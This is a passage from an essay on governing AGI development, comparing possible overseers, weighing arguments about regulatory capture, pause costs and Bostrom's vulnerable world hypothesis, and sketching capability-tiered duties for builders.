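The builder may also fear the government more than he fears thieves. *Snowdenizing UFAI* names the American defence and intelligence agencies as top candidates to create AGI, because they have the money, the staff and a precedent in the Manhattan Project. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the military might try to prevent the creation of such AI. They agreed that it would not. An inspector who reports to those agencies would therefore be a danger to the project, and a confidential inspection is reassuring only if the law limits whom the inspector may tell.

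### Comparing the possible overseers

The table gives rough judgements, and particular institutions could be much better or worse than their type.

| Overseer | Competence | Independence | Legitimacy | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Fair, if it can pay for experts | Weak if staff come from the industry and expect to return | Good, because it acts under law | High if the state wants the system |
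| Legislature | Low on technical matters | Fair, though donors have influence | The best of these | Moderate, since hundreds of members can't easily plot in secret |
| Court | Low, but it can hear experts | Strong in countries with free courts | Good | Low, since judges have no data centre |
| International body | Fair | Strong, except against its largest members | Good if many states join | Moderate, since members may copy what they see |
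| Independent evaluator | High | Depends on who pays and who grants access | Weak, since nobody elected it | Moderate |
| Rival laboratory | High | None | None | Very high |

No candidate is good by every criterion, and the most competent tend to have the weakest claim to decide for everyone. But an overseer who lacks expertise can get it from others, as a judge could by listening to evaluators for a week before deciding. Advice can't make an evaluator independent of a laboratory it depends on for access. So it seems sensible to let evaluators examine the system, a regulator make ordinary decisions under rules from the legislature, and a court hear appeals. Where an action requires joint consent from the builders and an outside party, that party should probably be people who could do nothing with the AGI by themselves.

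Experts whom an overseer consults can still disagree about the basics. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, considered the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably leave no room for humans. He thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he rejected them. Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself, and an overseer would have stopped him or let him continue depending on whether it took the institute's advice or his.

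Some people would rather trust the builders than an outside overseer. One LessWrong commenter preferred Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis to a randomly chosen bureaucrat. Another replied that he didn't want a bureaucrat in sole charge either. He wanted an assigned team to operate the system, under a committee that reported to the public. It is better to compare the builders with that arrangement, because few people who ask for oversight want to put one official in charge.

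The most ambitious arrangement is an international project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suggested conducting all AGI research in one United Nations project, where many nations could see the work, vote on each major training run and bring experts to argue about its safety. This would spread the temptation to misuse the system among governments that distrust one another. But it would also concentrate the research in one place, where a majority of the members might vote to use the system against the rest. His minimal proposal was that developers publicly report the capabilities of their internal systems, so that nobody could have a secret AGI. That would cover a small company that never releases its model, a case the American state laws mostly miss.

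### Capture and the power of the state

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thinks that controls on AI development could cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google. His argument runs roughly as follows:

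1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it.
2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service.
3. The people inside the permitted companies keep full access, and if AI becomes very powerful, so do they.
4. Everyone who wants power then tries to steal the models, or to get a senior job at one of those companies or at the agency that regulates them.

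Howard expects that a licensing board would become "potentially the most powerful group in the world" and that the companies it regulates would capture it. A captured agency serves the firms it is supposed to control, often because they supply its information and future employees. Howard would instead regulate the uses of AI, especially dangerous ones. He would protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, require disclosure when somebody connects an AI to them, and let everyone else have the models.

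Regulatory capture is a serious worry for small builders. Suppose a licence costs 2 million dollars in legal fees and paperwork. That is a tenth of the money Keen Technologies started with, and about what Anthropic spends on computing in half an hour. An incumbent might well support such a rule. So far, though, American states have put the heavier duties on large companies. Capture there would more likely mean large firms choosing who examines them.

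Howard's distinction between development and use has held up less well. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, so a rule about products would not have applied, even if one could call the break-in a use. He also believed there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1 percent. Relying on that estimate would be rash now that agents can do most of the engineering in a research project.

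Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, objects instead that governments have the wrong incentives. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live abroad or in the future, so they can't vote in the next election, but governments gain from better weapons and from favours to organised groups. His main example is nuclear technology, where states restricted civilian power and raced one another to build bombs. He also discusses the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that makes agencies study a project's effects before they approve it. Environmentalists fought for the law, but he says it now holds back solar and wind farms while oil and gas have exemptions. He recalls a Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning about the end of humanity and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

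One reply to Tabarrok was that a government can build military AI whether or not it regulates companies like OpenAI. Another was that although some laws are bad, others have worked well, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on the gases that damaged the ozone layer. An employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute added that many capable people there took both misuse and misalignment seriously, though he called this "contingent and precious". These replies show that Tabarrok has described a tendency that a well-designed law can sometimes overcome.

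The longer argument took place on LessWrong, in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. Kokotajlo accepted that regulation often misfires and thought regulatory capture was perhaps the most likely outcome, but said the world would be in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, distrusted that reasoning and saw a significant chance that strict regulation would itself lead to catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Someone who thinks disaster is 80 percent likely without strict rules is more likely to accept those dangers than someone who puts the chance at 10 percent.

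Matthew Barnett also counted the deaths that AGI could have prevented during a delay. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 percent of people died each year. If AGI would prevent nearly all those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 0.7 percent of the people now alive. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, the pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause right around the arrival of AGI would cut the risk by more than 10 points, but Barnett doubted it. A one-month review would have to cut the risk by only about 0.06 points, so this objection is much stronger against long pauses than against inspections.

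Uneven enforcement can do more damage than delay. Suppose a careful builder's AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless builder's has a 40 percent chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 27.5 percent. Now suppose only the careful builder obeys the rules. Inspection halves his risk, but it slows him so much that he finishes first only 30 percent of the time:

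(0.3 × 0.075) + (0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.30

An inspection that works as intended can still leave the world slightly worse off if it delays a careful builder while a careless one goes undetected. An overseer who can't find the careless builder should at least inspect the careful one quickly. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories about rules that backfire, urges anyone who proposes an AI policy to look for such harms.

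Fear of rivals can also lead governments to abandon oversight. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a belief, common among policymakers since 2022, that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules and winning the AI race. He thinks the national security problems are real but call for stronger rules. The calculation above partly supports him, because the danger came from one builder outside the rules. It also shows why a country may hesitate to adopt such rules alone.

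*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This answers much of the complaint about ignorant officials but not Howard's fear of their power, since a government that can regulate AI very competently can probably also use it that well.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

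The most sweeping argument for oversight would justify overseeing everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Any student could then have destroyed a city, and the materials would have been too common for any government to confiscate.

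The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation between states.
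3. People's motives vary widely. Many people are selfish, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or something equally bad. He claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but not that it is true.

Changing people's motives would not help much, because one person still willing to cause destruction might be enough. A general defence would therefore need much stronger global governance and what he calls preventive policing. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software screens the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and can send the police. He calculates that the system would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 percent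 of the world's output.

False accusations would be harder to accept than the financial cost. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. He suggests that after losing a few cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a test that wrongly accuses only 1 person in 10,000, and nobody has a test for predicting mass murder that is anywhere near that accurate.

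He acknowledges that such a system could help despots stay in power and that a world government could become a single point of failure, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. But he warns that the system would take many years to build, while the danger might become apparent only days in advance, so waiting for proof could be fatal. One compromise is to build the system and leave it mostly switched off, although whoever controls the switch would face moral hazard on the largest possible scale.

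His argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to people building AGI. It supports the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and building AGI is not condemned that widely. It would apply better if most countries had first made unauthorised AGI illegal, or if a model that anyone could download could design a plague.

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody had shown him data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Hanson also warned that rules made for extreme cases tend to be bad, and he criticized Bostrom for looking for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. The hacking skills of recent AI models are evidence of growing ability, but they are not the record of growing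 harm that Hanson asked for.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophe. The state would have to crush dissent to stay in power and do its job. At least 15 percent of people might resist it, and killing them would meet Bostrom's own definition of devastation. Governments have already killed people on an enormous scale, while Bostrom's "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is still hypothetical. The essay instead recommends speeding up technology in general, so that antidotes arrive sooner. For example, better vaccines and protective equipment could defeat bioterrorists without anyone watching every laboratory.

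That plan works only if the defences exist and arrive in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) doubts that they would for engineered diseases or attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, because a virus spreads while researchers look for a cure, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the balance between attack and defence as an open question, partly because work on defences can also help attackers. It adds that AI that lets a government see more could also be a means of social control.

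Other writers look for surveillance that would be hard for its operators to abuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests AI monitors whose memories are wiped after each check. A monitor could search a builder's files, report only whether he had broken a particular rule, and keep no record of the rest. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen sketches what he calls provably beneficial surveillance, because he wants to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society even if Bostrom's hypothesis is right. Monitors with no lasting memory would protect privacy much better than human officers. But someone would still write the rules, and a government that first used the monitors to find illegal AGI projects could later use them to find illegal opinions.

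### Lone hobbyists and funded teams

For now, little of this justifies watching hobbyists. Howard points out that gamers' graphics chips can also train models and that volunteers could link them over the internet, so a complete ban on unauthorised training would mean policing people's own computers. He quotes Yonadav Shavit, the designer of a scheme for monitoring AI chips, as calling such policing "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". A hobbyist who adapts last year's open-weight model can do little that thousands of others can't, so watching him in particular would achieve very little.

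A funded team has less reason to object to oversight than an unfunded one. It has already shown its plans to investors and signed contracts for chips, so a confidential inspector would only slightly increase the number of people who know about its work. A funded team is also far more likely to produce something new.

Duties could therefore rise with what a system can do. This is one possible scale:

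| What the system can do | What outsiders would require |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond older models that anyone can download | Ordinary liability for harm, with no licence or inspection |
| About as much as the best open-weight models | Tests for dangerous skills, and a confidential notice if it has any |
| As much as the leading laboratories' models | Inspection during development and strong protection for the weights |
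| Possibly enough for a decisive advantage | Joint consent for every important use |

Bostrom makes a related suggestion for biology. A dangerous technique may at first need special equipment and training, so screening the people in the relevant laboratories would help for a few years. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. The equivalent for AI is to let people use the most dangerous models only through a service, which Howard opposes. Both have a point, and their disagreement is largely about whether a given ability is more useful to attackers or to defenders.

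A scale like this would be hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. A builder might reach the third row of the table before anyone had inspected him. The duty would have to begin when he saw the test result, and he could avoid it by not testing. Regulators could make honesty easier by promising that a builder who reports promptly may keep his model and his secrets while they examine it. They could also pay for the tests, which a hobbyist can't always afford.

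The level of capability that matters also depends on the danger. A system that would justify joint consent this year may no longer need it in three years, once everybody has something similar. But the ability to design a plague doesn't become safer when more people have it, so the duties for systems with that ability would have to stay in place as the cost fell, and would eventually reach people working at home. Screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines would then probably protect people better than any inspection of the builders, without anybody having to look at a hobbyist's computer.
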